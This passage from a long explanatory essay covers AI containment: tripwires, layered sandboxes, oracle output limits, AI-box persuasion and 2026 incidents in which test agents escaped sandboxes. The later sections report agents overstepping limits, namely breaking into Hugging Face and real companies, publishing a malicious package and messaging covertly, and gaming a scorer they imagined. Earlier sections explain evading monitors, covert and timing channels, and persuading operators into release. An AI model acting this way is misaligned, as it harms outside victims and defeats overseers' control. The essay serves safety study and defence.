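Barriers block actions, and tripwires reveal attempts to get past them. Babcock and colleagues distinguish technical tripwires from semantic ones.

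A technical tripwire monitors how a system runs, which doesn't require understanding the system's plans. It might detect code running where none should be, or a change to the system's own files. *The AGI Containment Problem* suggests a tool that pauses a virtual machine and compares everything running in it with a list of approved code. This suits a system that runs a fixed program much better than a programming agent, whose job is to write new code. Decoys work better for such an agent. For example, a fake password that no legitimate task requires should never appear in a login attempt, so a single use is strong evidence that something is wrong.

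A semantic tripwire is meant to detect signs of a harmful plan, such as an intention to deceive the developers. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues thought it was too early to design one because nobody knew what algorithms an advanced system would use. Language models have since made a limited version possible. They write out much of their reasoning in words, which another model can read, and researchers can train detectors on the numbers inside the model as it works. Neither method captures all of the model's computation, but they can still catch a model that plans a break-in openly.

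Tripwires belong outside the layer where the system runs, so that it can't switch them off or study them. Describing its experience with long-running models, OpenAI said that such a model can learn the blind spots of the system that approves its actions and work around them. The approval system had judged actions one at a time. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and, among other changes, began monitoring whole sequences of actions to see where they were leading. This makes the blind spots smaller, but a model that meets the same monitor thousands of times can still learn from what it blocks. Varying the checks helps, and so does recording some violations silently while people decide what to do.

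False alarms are a more ordinary problem. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 runs a day, ten of which involve a real attempt to get past a barrier. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. Staff then receive about 1,009 alarms a day, nine of them real. After a week of investigating harmless runs, they will expect the next alarm to be false too. Babcock and colleagues warned that developers might therefore ignore or disable a tripwire, "to disastrous effect".

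A second, more careful check can make the alarms usable. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps eight of the nine real ones, people see about 18 alarms, nearly half of them real. However, one more attempt is missed, and the second check takes extra computing power.

An alarm can be correct and still not lead anyone to stop the system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. Nothing required them to halt the run while they were unsure what the activity meant.

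Another weakness was that the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the tests involved in the breach, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. But it had already improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate probably makes them look better than they are. They might do worse on a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

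### The arithmetic of defence in depth

Defence in depth means arranging several barriers so that the failure of one does not open the others. Suppose that untrusted code has to get past an operating-system sandbox, a virtual machine and a network filter, and that each of them fails once in a hundred attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

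Now suppose that every sandbox can also reach a shared service, and that a flaw in this service would let an agent bypass all three barriers at once. If the service fails once in two hundred attempts, the chance of an escape is 0.5% plus roughly one in a million, so nearly all the risk comes from the service. Making each barrier ten times stronger would reduce their joint failure rate to one in a billion but leave the total chance of an escape at about 0.5%.

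| Design | Chance of escape per attempt | Chance of at least one escape in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One barrier | 1 in 100 | More than 99.9% |
| Three independent barriers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Three barriers and the shared service | About 1 in 200 | 99.3% |
| Three barriers, each ten times stronger, and the shared service | About 1 in 200 | 99.3% |

These invented numbers illustrate a real pattern. In July 2026, a flaw in a shared software store let OpenAI's agents escape sandboxes that the company had tested. *The AGI Containment Problem* had anticipated the general danger. In its sample design, a few routes run from the system's outputs straight to the outer layers. The paper ranks these routes as more critical to defend because they leave the whole container with fewer effective layers.

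Barrier failures can also be linked without a shared service, because some attackers are better than others. Suppose nine attempts in ten come from agents that can't beat any of the three barriers, and the tenth comes from an agent that beats each of them one time in ten. Each barrier still fails once in a hundred attempts overall. But all three fail together once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often as the one in a million you get by multiplying their failure rates. Failure rates from tests on weaker models are therefore a poor guide to what a stronger one will do.

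The figure of one in a million assumes that an agent has to beat all three barriers in one go. If it can keep its progress, it needs an average of 100 attempts per barrier, or about 300 for all three. This difference is the best argument for combining barriers with tripwires and frequent resets. Babcock and colleagues wanted systems that would detect when code had broken through one layer, so that developers could shut it down before it started on the next. An agent also loses its progress if the operator deletes its virtual machine after every task, provided that it can't store notes anywhere else.

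### OpenAI's rebuilt training environment

After the July breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, set out a plan to use stronger sandboxes for untrusted code and for any software that an attacker could compromise through a model's outputs, remove vulnerable shared services, cut back permanent privileges and have the company's own models attack the barriers continuously. OpenAI designed the network controls so that compromising one task or one supporting service would not by itself open a route to the internet. This is an attempt to remove the one-in-two-hundred path in the arithmetic above.

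Detectors inside the model check every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. Under the plan, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system raises a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas in June the people on call could let a doubtful run continue.

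The two periods add up to as much as an hour, about the time Palisade's agents needed to set up a working copy of a model on another machine. OpenAI says its eventual goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Automation would remove the delay, but every false alarm of a severe case would then stop real work.

These measures take considerable computing power and time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. These are medium costs on the 2017 scale, and OpenAI accepted them much as Babcock and colleagues had predicted, although only after an accident.

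The August measures did not prevent another failure. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a model in training got online through a badly configured name server on 20 September, and that OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days. On 23 October, OpenAI described a more thorough redesign in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

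The main change is an "offline world". OpenAI saves and indexes a large collection of web pages, and its models practise searching and browsing on these copies without a live internet connection. According to *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), all reinforcement learning for OpenAI's frontier models now works this way.

Saved pages are less useful for practising anything interactive, such as placing an order. The article points to WebArena, an independent research project that built working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites for anyone to run on their own machines. A test can then check whether an agent asked to create a new project on such a site did so. Building these copies takes much more work than saving a page, and they cover only the sites somebody has chosen to imitate.

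Around the offline world are several layers:

- Each task has its own permissions for tools, files and services. Agents that are supposed to cooperate can share particular resources and nothing more.
- On Linux machines, risky code runs in a restricted software container inside a light virtual machine, so code that gets out of the container has not yet reached the physical server.
- Two network controls surround the server: firewalls, and security groups, which are lists of permitted connections in a cloud system. They should hold even if a model takes over the whole server.
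- Identity and permission rules limit which cloud services anyone can use from there.
- A monitoring system looks for unauthorised activity, and researchers can pause a run.

The two network controls are separate barriers only if a single mistake can't open both. If a team manages them from the same settings page, with the same list of exceptions, they are effectively one barrier.

A reader on Hacker News asked why OpenAI didn't unplug the network cable. The company answered that it still needs some outside connections to collect measurements, keep logs and check identities. Two of these uses serve safety. For example, logs that never leave the server are easier for an intruder to alter. These connections are also the most likely place for another shared-service failure, and much of the testing focused on them.

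### What the red-teaming found

Red-teaming means attacking one's own defences to find their weaknesses. *The AGI Containment Problem* suggested putting a human security researcher in the position an AI system would occupy. OpenAI gave the job to teams of its strongest models, including the then unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber. The models tried to get online, cross internal boundaries and pass messages between tasks that should have been isolated. According to Constantin, they used hundreds of billions of tokens, which is far more text than a human team could produce.

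In some tests, OpenAI assumed that the sandbox had already failed and that the agents had evaded the monitoring. It gave the agents full control of a server in a specially built copy of the environment to test the outer network controls alone. This is a sensible way to test defence in depth, because a test can't show whether an outer barrier works if attackers never reach it.

The weaknesses fell into three classes.

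| Class of weakness | What changed |
|---|---|
| Combinations of software flaws that let agents out of micro virtual machines | OpenAI sent fixes to the Linux kernel and to three open-source projects for running isolated code: Kata Containers, gVisor and Docker's Moby |
| Permitted services that gave more network access than intended | OpenAI repaired the flaws |
| Signals between isolated tasks on the same hardware | OpenAI added monitoring for the signals |

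The repairs to the open-source projects also help everyone else who uses that software. The signals are a modern example of Lampson's covert channels, and OpenAI's response resembles the cheaper of his two remedies. Closing such channels completely would require running isolated tasks on separate hardware, which would leave expensive machines partly idle.

People disagreed about how alarming the results were. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (2026), which carried the same article as ifeng, notes that in most of the signalling tests the agents had hints about where to look or how to encode a message. The agents attacking the network controls had source code, configuration files and documents about known flaws. One critic complained that the agents had been given all the tools, while others thought a test should favour the attacker. The second view is right for judging a barrier, because a future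 model may discover what these agents were told. But the results don't show how often a model would try any of this during normal training.

OpenAI said that the agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, and that it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. The first statement deserves some caution because OpenAI built the barriers, supplied the attackers and judged the outcome. Babcock and colleagues quote a saying in computer security that "anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break". OpenAI's monitors and attackers may also miss the same things if they are closely related models. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would join its next round of security testing. They will bring their own methods but use OpenAI's models.

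Independent reviewers would need something specific to check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. One reason is that calculating the reliability of layered defences requires a failure rate for each layer. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, but nobody has a reliable failure rate for a virtual machine under attack by a model that doesn't exist yet.

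### How other organisations' barriers compare

The UK AI Security Institute's sandboxing guide has separate scales for tools, host and network. On these scales, OpenAI's October design is permissive about tools, since models may browse, run code and operate a computer. It is strict about the host, with a software container inside a virtual machine, and stricter still about the network. This combination makes sense for training, where a model has to practise with realistic tools but rarely needs the current version of a web page. To test how well an agent handles live websites, a laboratory would have to relax the network controls, and could compensate by removing the command line.

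OpenAI's offline world stops an agent from reaching outsiders. To protect a test's score, a developer also needs to keep the testing program outside the sandbox, as the institute's software does.

Constantin reports that Anthropic made a similar change on 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, when it cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's earlier cap on outbound traffic protects weights, and its removal of keys from the sandbox protects credentials. Both companies have therefore moved to keeping research models offline, after years of giving many of them some internet access. OpenAI presents its rule as a response to the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and says the rule will last until better safeguards exist.

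Neither company can apply the same rule to its customers, because an agent that books flights or repairs a live website needs the real internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, therefore assigns sandboxes to the research stage, alignment tests and close monitoring to use by OpenAI's own staff, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment to public use. Models still in development may not have finished their safety training, which is a good reason to contain them most strictly. But the barriers become weaker as a model gets more users and more access, and its developers then rely largely on what they learned about it while it was offline.

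## Can a contained system work through its operators and its outputs?

Even if technical barriers stop a system from breaking out, a person can still let it out. Operators run a contained system because they want its output, and they act on that output, perhaps by installing a program or changing a design. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a system in a perfect box affects the world through its answers. It might win more freedom by pretending to be kind, offering bribes or making threats, or giving an answer whose consequences lead to its release much later.

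A person may free a contained system without realising it. Babcock and colleagues warned that the action required, such as plugging something in, can look harmless, especially to a non-expert. The system might reach such a person through a message hidden in an image.

Displaying a contained system's output can sometimes be enough to compromise the operator's computer. Text on a command line can include special sequences of characters that change colours or move the cursor. Slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* list past flaws in xterm, a common program for displaying such text, that let certain sequences run commands on the reader's computer. Software that opens images has had similar flaws. Operators can reduce this risk by converting output to a very simple format and viewing it on a machine that holds nothing of value, but they still have to decide whether to believe the output.

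### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky's 2002 role-plays tested the most direct approach, in which the system asks its gatekeeper to let it out. After the second game, he wrote down rules. The person playing the AI may lie and manipulate, but can't offer real money or make real threats. A release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily, not if they are tricked into typing the words. The gatekeeper may reject every argument, or even drop out of character.

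Some of these rules make the game harder for the AI player than it would be for a real system, which could use tricks and bribes. Others make it easier, because the gatekeeper has sole authority to open the box and can't consult real colleagues. The AI player also decides the result of any test within the story, so a gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer has to accept that the AI has supplied one.

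Yudkowsky persuaded both gatekeepers in 2002. He later played three more games for larger stakes, winning one and losing two. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, so only one was an escape. Another player describes losing as the gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

These games show that some people who expect to refuse can change their minds within hours, but there have been too few games to tell how often this would happen, and players may be more likely to write about surprising results. Yudkowsky's rules keep the conversations secret so that readers can't say the winning argument wouldn't have worked on them. Secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether a gatekeeper was persuaded or agreed to lose to draw attention to the danger of AI. A gatekeeper who gives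 in risks very little, whereas a real operator would risk losing a job and possibly causing a disaster.

Yudkowsky suggested a test in which the AI would have to convince most or all of a committee of gatekeepers. This would be closer to how a careful laboratory makes decisions.

### How persuasive are current models?

Controlled experiments now provide better evidence about persuasion, though not about escape. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world championship debaters, who could choose their issues, research them in advance and earn bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive. They kept their advantage even after the experts practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at key moments.

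The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. A laboratory could impose the same limits on a contained system, but the system would still be as persuasive as a coached expert.

Earlier results were less clear. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say whether models or humans were more persuasive overall. It pooled studies that predate the strongest models of 2026, so the newer experiments are a better guide to what operators face now. Developers may also be able to make a model more persuasive without making it larger. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a study of 76,977 people and 19 models, linked persuasiveness to prompt wording and the later stages of training.

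Models can also persuade people of false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could increase belief in conspiracy theories, and that later corrections reversed the effect. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting them, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. These safeguards are useful against a dishonest customer, but they work only if the model follows its instructions and training, and containment has to work even if it doesn't.

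*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that models were more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade, but that listeners complied less over repeated interactions once they found the AI unreliable. Operators may therefore learn to distrust a system that often misleads them. A system trying to escape containment would do better to mislead them only once, after months of being honest and useful.

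None of these experiments involved asking a trained employee to break a safety rule. Changing someone's opinion on a political issue is easier than getting them to do something that could end their career. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the key question is whether a system can quickly turn persuasion into authority over something critical. This depends partly on the organisation, because the system has to convince only one engineer if that engineer can open the container alone.

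### Oracles and safe questions

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the oracle, a confined AI system that can only answer questions, so it can affect the world only through its users. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) describes further precautions, such as allowing only yes-or-no answers and resetting the oracle after each question so that it can't manipulate people over a long series of answers.

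*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes oracles as safer than general AI systems but not particularly safe, because people can fall into traps or come to depend on the answers. People can become dependent even if the oracle never deceives them. A team that has received 500 correct answers will probably check the next one less carefully.

In 2012, Yampolskiy proposed a protocol with several levels of communication. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the higher levels restrict inputs and outputs more tightly. Under the strictest rules, operators ask only a few "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without the system.

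Suppose that scientists have two possible cures for a disease and know that exactly one works. Testing each takes three years. If they pick which to test first at random, they will have a cure after 4.5 years on average. A correct answer from the oracle reduces this to three years, and a wrong answer means waiting six years, which is no worse than an unlucky guess.

Few important questions are this well defined. Each useful answer also gives the operators a reason to allow a slightly longer one next time, so a strict protocol may loosen without anyone deciding to abandon it.

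Armstrong and O'Rourke instead tried to remove the oracle's reason to manipulate its readers. Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the operators ask it for next month's oil price. In one case out of a hundred, chosen at random, a machine hides the answer, waits a month and rewards the oracle according to how close it was. In the other 99 cases, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads the answer. It can't know which case it is in, and a manipulative answer earns nothing in either, so its best strategy is to predict accurately.

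The weakness is that the oracle predicts what will happen if nobody sees the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies whose profits changed when people read the forecast. A company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 once the oracle publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero only when nobody saw the forecast. The design also assumes that the system pursues only the reward its designers chose and can't corrupt the machine that delivers it. If training produced some other goal, the system might still have an incentive to manipulate its readers.

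### Counting the possible messages

A simpler approach is to limit how many bits the system can output. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as yes and no. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages, so n bits allow 2ⁿ messages.

| Output | Information | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 bit | 2 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 10 bits | 1,024 |
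| Ten such answers every day for a year | 3,650 bits | A number with about 1,100 digits |
| A page of 1,000 words | About 6,000 bits | A number with about 1,800 digits |

The last row assumes that a page has about 6,000 characters and that ordinary English, because it is so predictable, carries roughly one bit per character. A system that didn't have to write natural English could fit several times as much information into the same space.

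At one bit per character, ten bits hold about as much information as two short words, which is not enough for an argument. People could also read every possible message before asking the questions, which they couldn't do if the output were a page of text. There are 1,024 possible messages, so reading them at a minute each would take about 17 hours.

The third row shows why operators have to count all the information they receive from the system over time. They also have to count information outside the content of the answers, such as their timing. If a system can choose between 16 distinguishable delays before each answer, every delay adds four bits, so ten one-bit answers carry 50 bits instead of ten. Releasing all the answers together at a fixed time closes this channel. Babcock and colleagues also mention securely shuffling the answers before anyone sees them.

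Splitting a question between two systems can defeat a limit on message length. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each oracle can give only 32 answers, all of them safe alone, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If the operators can't judge the first half until they have the second, each oracle could contribute half of a dangerous message. The solution is to check the first answer, reward that oracle and shut it down before asking the other.

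The number of bits limits how many different messages the system can send, but not how much harm one of them can do. If the operators ask, "Is the new model safe to connect to the internet?", a false "yes" is only one bit but could undo every other precaution. A single bit would be just as dangerous if it decided whether a government treated a missile warning as real. Armstrong and O'Rourke think that a yes or a no is highly unlikely to free an oracle. That is reasonable for a question about share prices, but not for one about the oracle's own container. Operators therefore have to limit what depends on each answer as well as its length.

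### Encrypted computation

An extreme measure is to run the whole system in encrypted form. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The intermediate steps are meaningless to anyone without the key, which the operators keep elsewhere. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this as a way to box an AI system. The system's predictions and actions would also be encrypted, and a person with the key could choose which to decrypt.

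Hidden signals would then be much less useful to the system. If it sent data out through a faulty network rule, whoever received the data would see only noise. The protection ends when an operator decrypts an answer, because having been encrypted doesn't make a message less persuasive. Encryption also hinders monitoring, since a tripwire can't read the system's reasoning without the key.

The main obstacle is speed. Encrypted computation has usually been thousands of times slower than ordinary computation, and sometimes far worse, depending on the task and the hardware. An answer that now takes a minute would take almost 17 hours if computation were 1,000 times slower, and nearly two years if it were a million times slower. Babcock and colleagues therefore class the method as heavy containment. It might suit a small model that answers a few important questions, but nobody could train or test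 a leading model this way at a reasonable cost.

### Careless and disloyal staff

Some people might release a system without any persuasion. An employee may do so because they believe that confining it is cruel or that everyone should have access to it. More often, a tired or stressed employee may release it by mistake.

The usual advice is to let very few people deal with the system, and to screen and train them carefully. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would release it if they had the chance. The chance that at least one person would release it is 0.5% in a team of five and 63% among 1,000 employees. Requiring two people to approve any release lowers the risk further, unless the system can talk to both of them or one signs whatever the other has signed.

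Training has to include people who never talk to the system, such as technicians and cleaners, because they may not know which ordinary actions are dangerous. Babcock and colleagues also recommend independent real-time supervision, tested with varied drills. In one drill, a colleague might make an urgent, plausible request to connect a cable. They add that alarms may need to omit some details of what the system did, since those details could contain a message to the staff. Omitting them makes the alarm harder to investigate, so a small separate team might need access to the full record.

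Slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* suggest deciding who may see each kind of output. They treat output that the system controls only indirectly as safer, and publication as much riskier than showing something to developers. For example, a system is less able to persuade people through a graph of memory use than through an essay. But the few people selected to see the output will be the most exposed to the system's arguments, and expertise doesn't make them immune to persuasion.

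### Is such a narrow channel worth having?

A natural objection is that these restrictions remove the reason for building the system. Companies want AI to write software, design drugs and explain its conclusions, and a system limited to ten yes-or-no answers can't do any of this.

The objection is right about most commercial work, but some valuable questions have answers that are short or easy to check. If a system factors a very large number, anyone can multiply the factors to confirm the result. Mathematical proofs are a more important example. The system can write a proof in a formal language and a simple program can check every step, so no person has to read the proof, which may be far longer than a page. The checker can keep the proof inside the container and report only "valid" or "invalid", a single bit that the operators have good reason to trust.

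The checker then becomes part of the container, and a flaw in it could let a malicious file take control of the machine or get an invalid proof accepted. People also have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. Mathematicians who want to understand why a theorem is true will want to read the proof, and reading it reopens the wider channel.

The method works less well where answers are hard to check. A formal proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification forbids everything harmful. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could give answers that are hard to verify and that serve a plan its users don't know about. A proposed drug may take years to test, and a plan for the economy might never have a clean test. For these questions, keeping the answer short makes it safer to read but does little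 to reduce the risk of acting on it.

### From oracles to agents

A language model without a harness is close to an oracle, but a harness carries out the model's requests, often with no person in between. An agent that issues 300 commands of 200 characters each produces 60,000 characters, about ten times as many as the page in the table. Nobody can check every possible message of that length in advance, and limiting the agent's output to a few bits would make it useless.

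Agents may also deal with people who never agreed to be gatekeepers. For example, one agent tried to pressure a software maintainer. An operator can limit whom an agent may contact or require approval before it publishes anything, but these rules slow work that involves many outsiders.

Operators often have a person approve an agent's risky steps before it takes them. The person only answers yes or no, but their answer depends on the text they read first, which the agent may have written. Suppose an agent asks for permission to "repair the network settings so the tests can run", when the command would open a connection to the internet. Showing the reviewer the exact command, with a description from a separate program, gives the agent less influence over the decision. If the reviewer can't chat with the agent, the agent can't keep arguing after a refusal.

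Reviewers who see hundreds of requests a day will start approving them out of habit, so operators have to reserve human approval for the few that matter most. Requests for more access or changes to the monitoring are good candidates. The agent could submit these on a fixed form with a short list of options, even if it writes freely in the rest of its work. The form would not prevent harm the agent can do with permissions it already has, such as putting a hidden flaw in a program that people later install elsewhere.

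## What happened when test environments failed to hold AI agents in 2026?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents broke through the barriers around them. Anthropic's agents used an internet connection that was open by mistake, and the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access.

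The tests were routine checks of how well a model can hack, which a developer needs to know before releasing it. Testers give the model a practice target and ask it to break in, often to retrieve hidden text called a flag. They usually switch off the filters that would stop a customer from doing this, because the filters would also hide what the model can do. Since the agent then has fewer safeguards than usual, the testers depend on the container to keep the attack away from everyone else.

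### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The trouble at OpenAI began in training. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files on the internet, which the agent could not reach. The agent looked for a way around the restriction and tried, unsuccessfully, to attack a shared internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board even though they were supposed to be working alone.

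By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. At about the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the message board and some forbidden internet access. These were the two main elements of the July attack, which happened more than six weeks later.

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. On 26 June, agents taking the test gained administrator control of the service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call let the test go on. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic overloaded the service late on 4 July and it stopped working.

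Responders discovered only then that an intruder had administrator-level access to the service. On 5 and 6 July they took it offline, removed the login that all the sandboxes shared, blocked the flaw and started a fresh copy. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The repair closed the route that responders had found, but the sandboxes could still reach a service of the same kind, with other flaws that nobody had found yet. The incident response leaders also did not yet understand that agents had been using the service to talk to each other.

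### From the shared service to Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents again used flaws in the shared service to reach the internet, and they set up a new message board the same day. Many of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. Part of that training took place while the first message board was in use, so the model may have learned to look for one.

On 9 July, one of these agents took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then bypassed them by going through the shared service, which the controls allowed as an exception.

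The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used stolen credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle users' datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after reaching the first of these processes.

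Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, agents that were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure set off another alert. Responders investigating that alert on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and OpenAI concluded from this that its agents were probably the attackers. It made the incident public on 21 July and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July.

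During the attack on OpenAI's own systems, an agent running on a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used them to regain administrator control. This matters for container design because the service outlasted the temporary sandboxes, which made one agent's progress available to the next.

The outside review *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers, from the AI evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the main model and had to let the company remove non-public information from their report.

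### What drove OpenAI's agents

OpenAI found that the agents' behaviour depended heavily on their task. Models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, despite many attempts. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The test's makers had warned that some tasks might be impossible, but an unsolved task may just be very hard.

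Agents were also more likely to join the message board when they had a larger reasoning budget. OpenAI had given some of them far larger budgets than its customers can use, to measure the models' maximum ability. The effect of budget is hard to separate from that of task difficulty, because an agent with an easy task finishes early and has less time to find the board. Both findings are consistent with agents trying the intended route first and turning to forbidden ones when that fails.

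Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original and copied it, and the automated grader gave it full credit. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice website that offered no way to set one. It took administrator control of its machine, changed the time and earned its reward. When OpenAI later reread the reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

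A training run contains a huge number of exercises, some of which are broken. A grader that checks only the result will reward an agent that gets around the fault, but not one that gives up. Over many exercises, the model learns to look for a workaround when a tool is missing or a connection is blocked, although nobody at OpenAI had set out to teach it this.

The agents' mistaken belief about how they would be scored also contributed. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. They did not submit the flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received a perfect score.

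Most of what followed was an attempt to fool this imaginary scorer. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 had shown interest in the scorer or its code. OpenAI's account differs a little, describing the agents as looking for solutions online. In both accounts, the agents attacked a real company to get a better mark in a test. The exact mixture of motives is uncertain because Wijk and colleagues used AI systems to sort the agents' reasoning, and the reviewers had no time to check the results closely.

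### The open network at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents across six runs.

Each time, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models did not have to break through any barrier to reach the internet, and they got into the victims' systems with basic methods such as trying weak passwords.

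Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

In a practice exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking an invented company whose name happened to match a real company's web address. In four runs it had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company and broke in, obtaining credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

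Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python programmers install software from. It spent hundreds of steps trying to register the email address it needed for an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company and leaked credentials, which the model used to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the whole environment was staged.

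An unnamed research model, assuming that everything it reached was simulated, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It later noticed that the machine it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped on its own.

Anthropic and Irregular did not detect the intrusions at the time, and neither did the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July. Anthropic started looking on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in the logs for up to three months, as the earliest of these runs took place in April.

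The July count was too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, adds a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This brings the total to seven runs. The first search had relied on AI agents to find the relevant records, and the agents missed a batch. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

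### Did the models really think it was a simulation?

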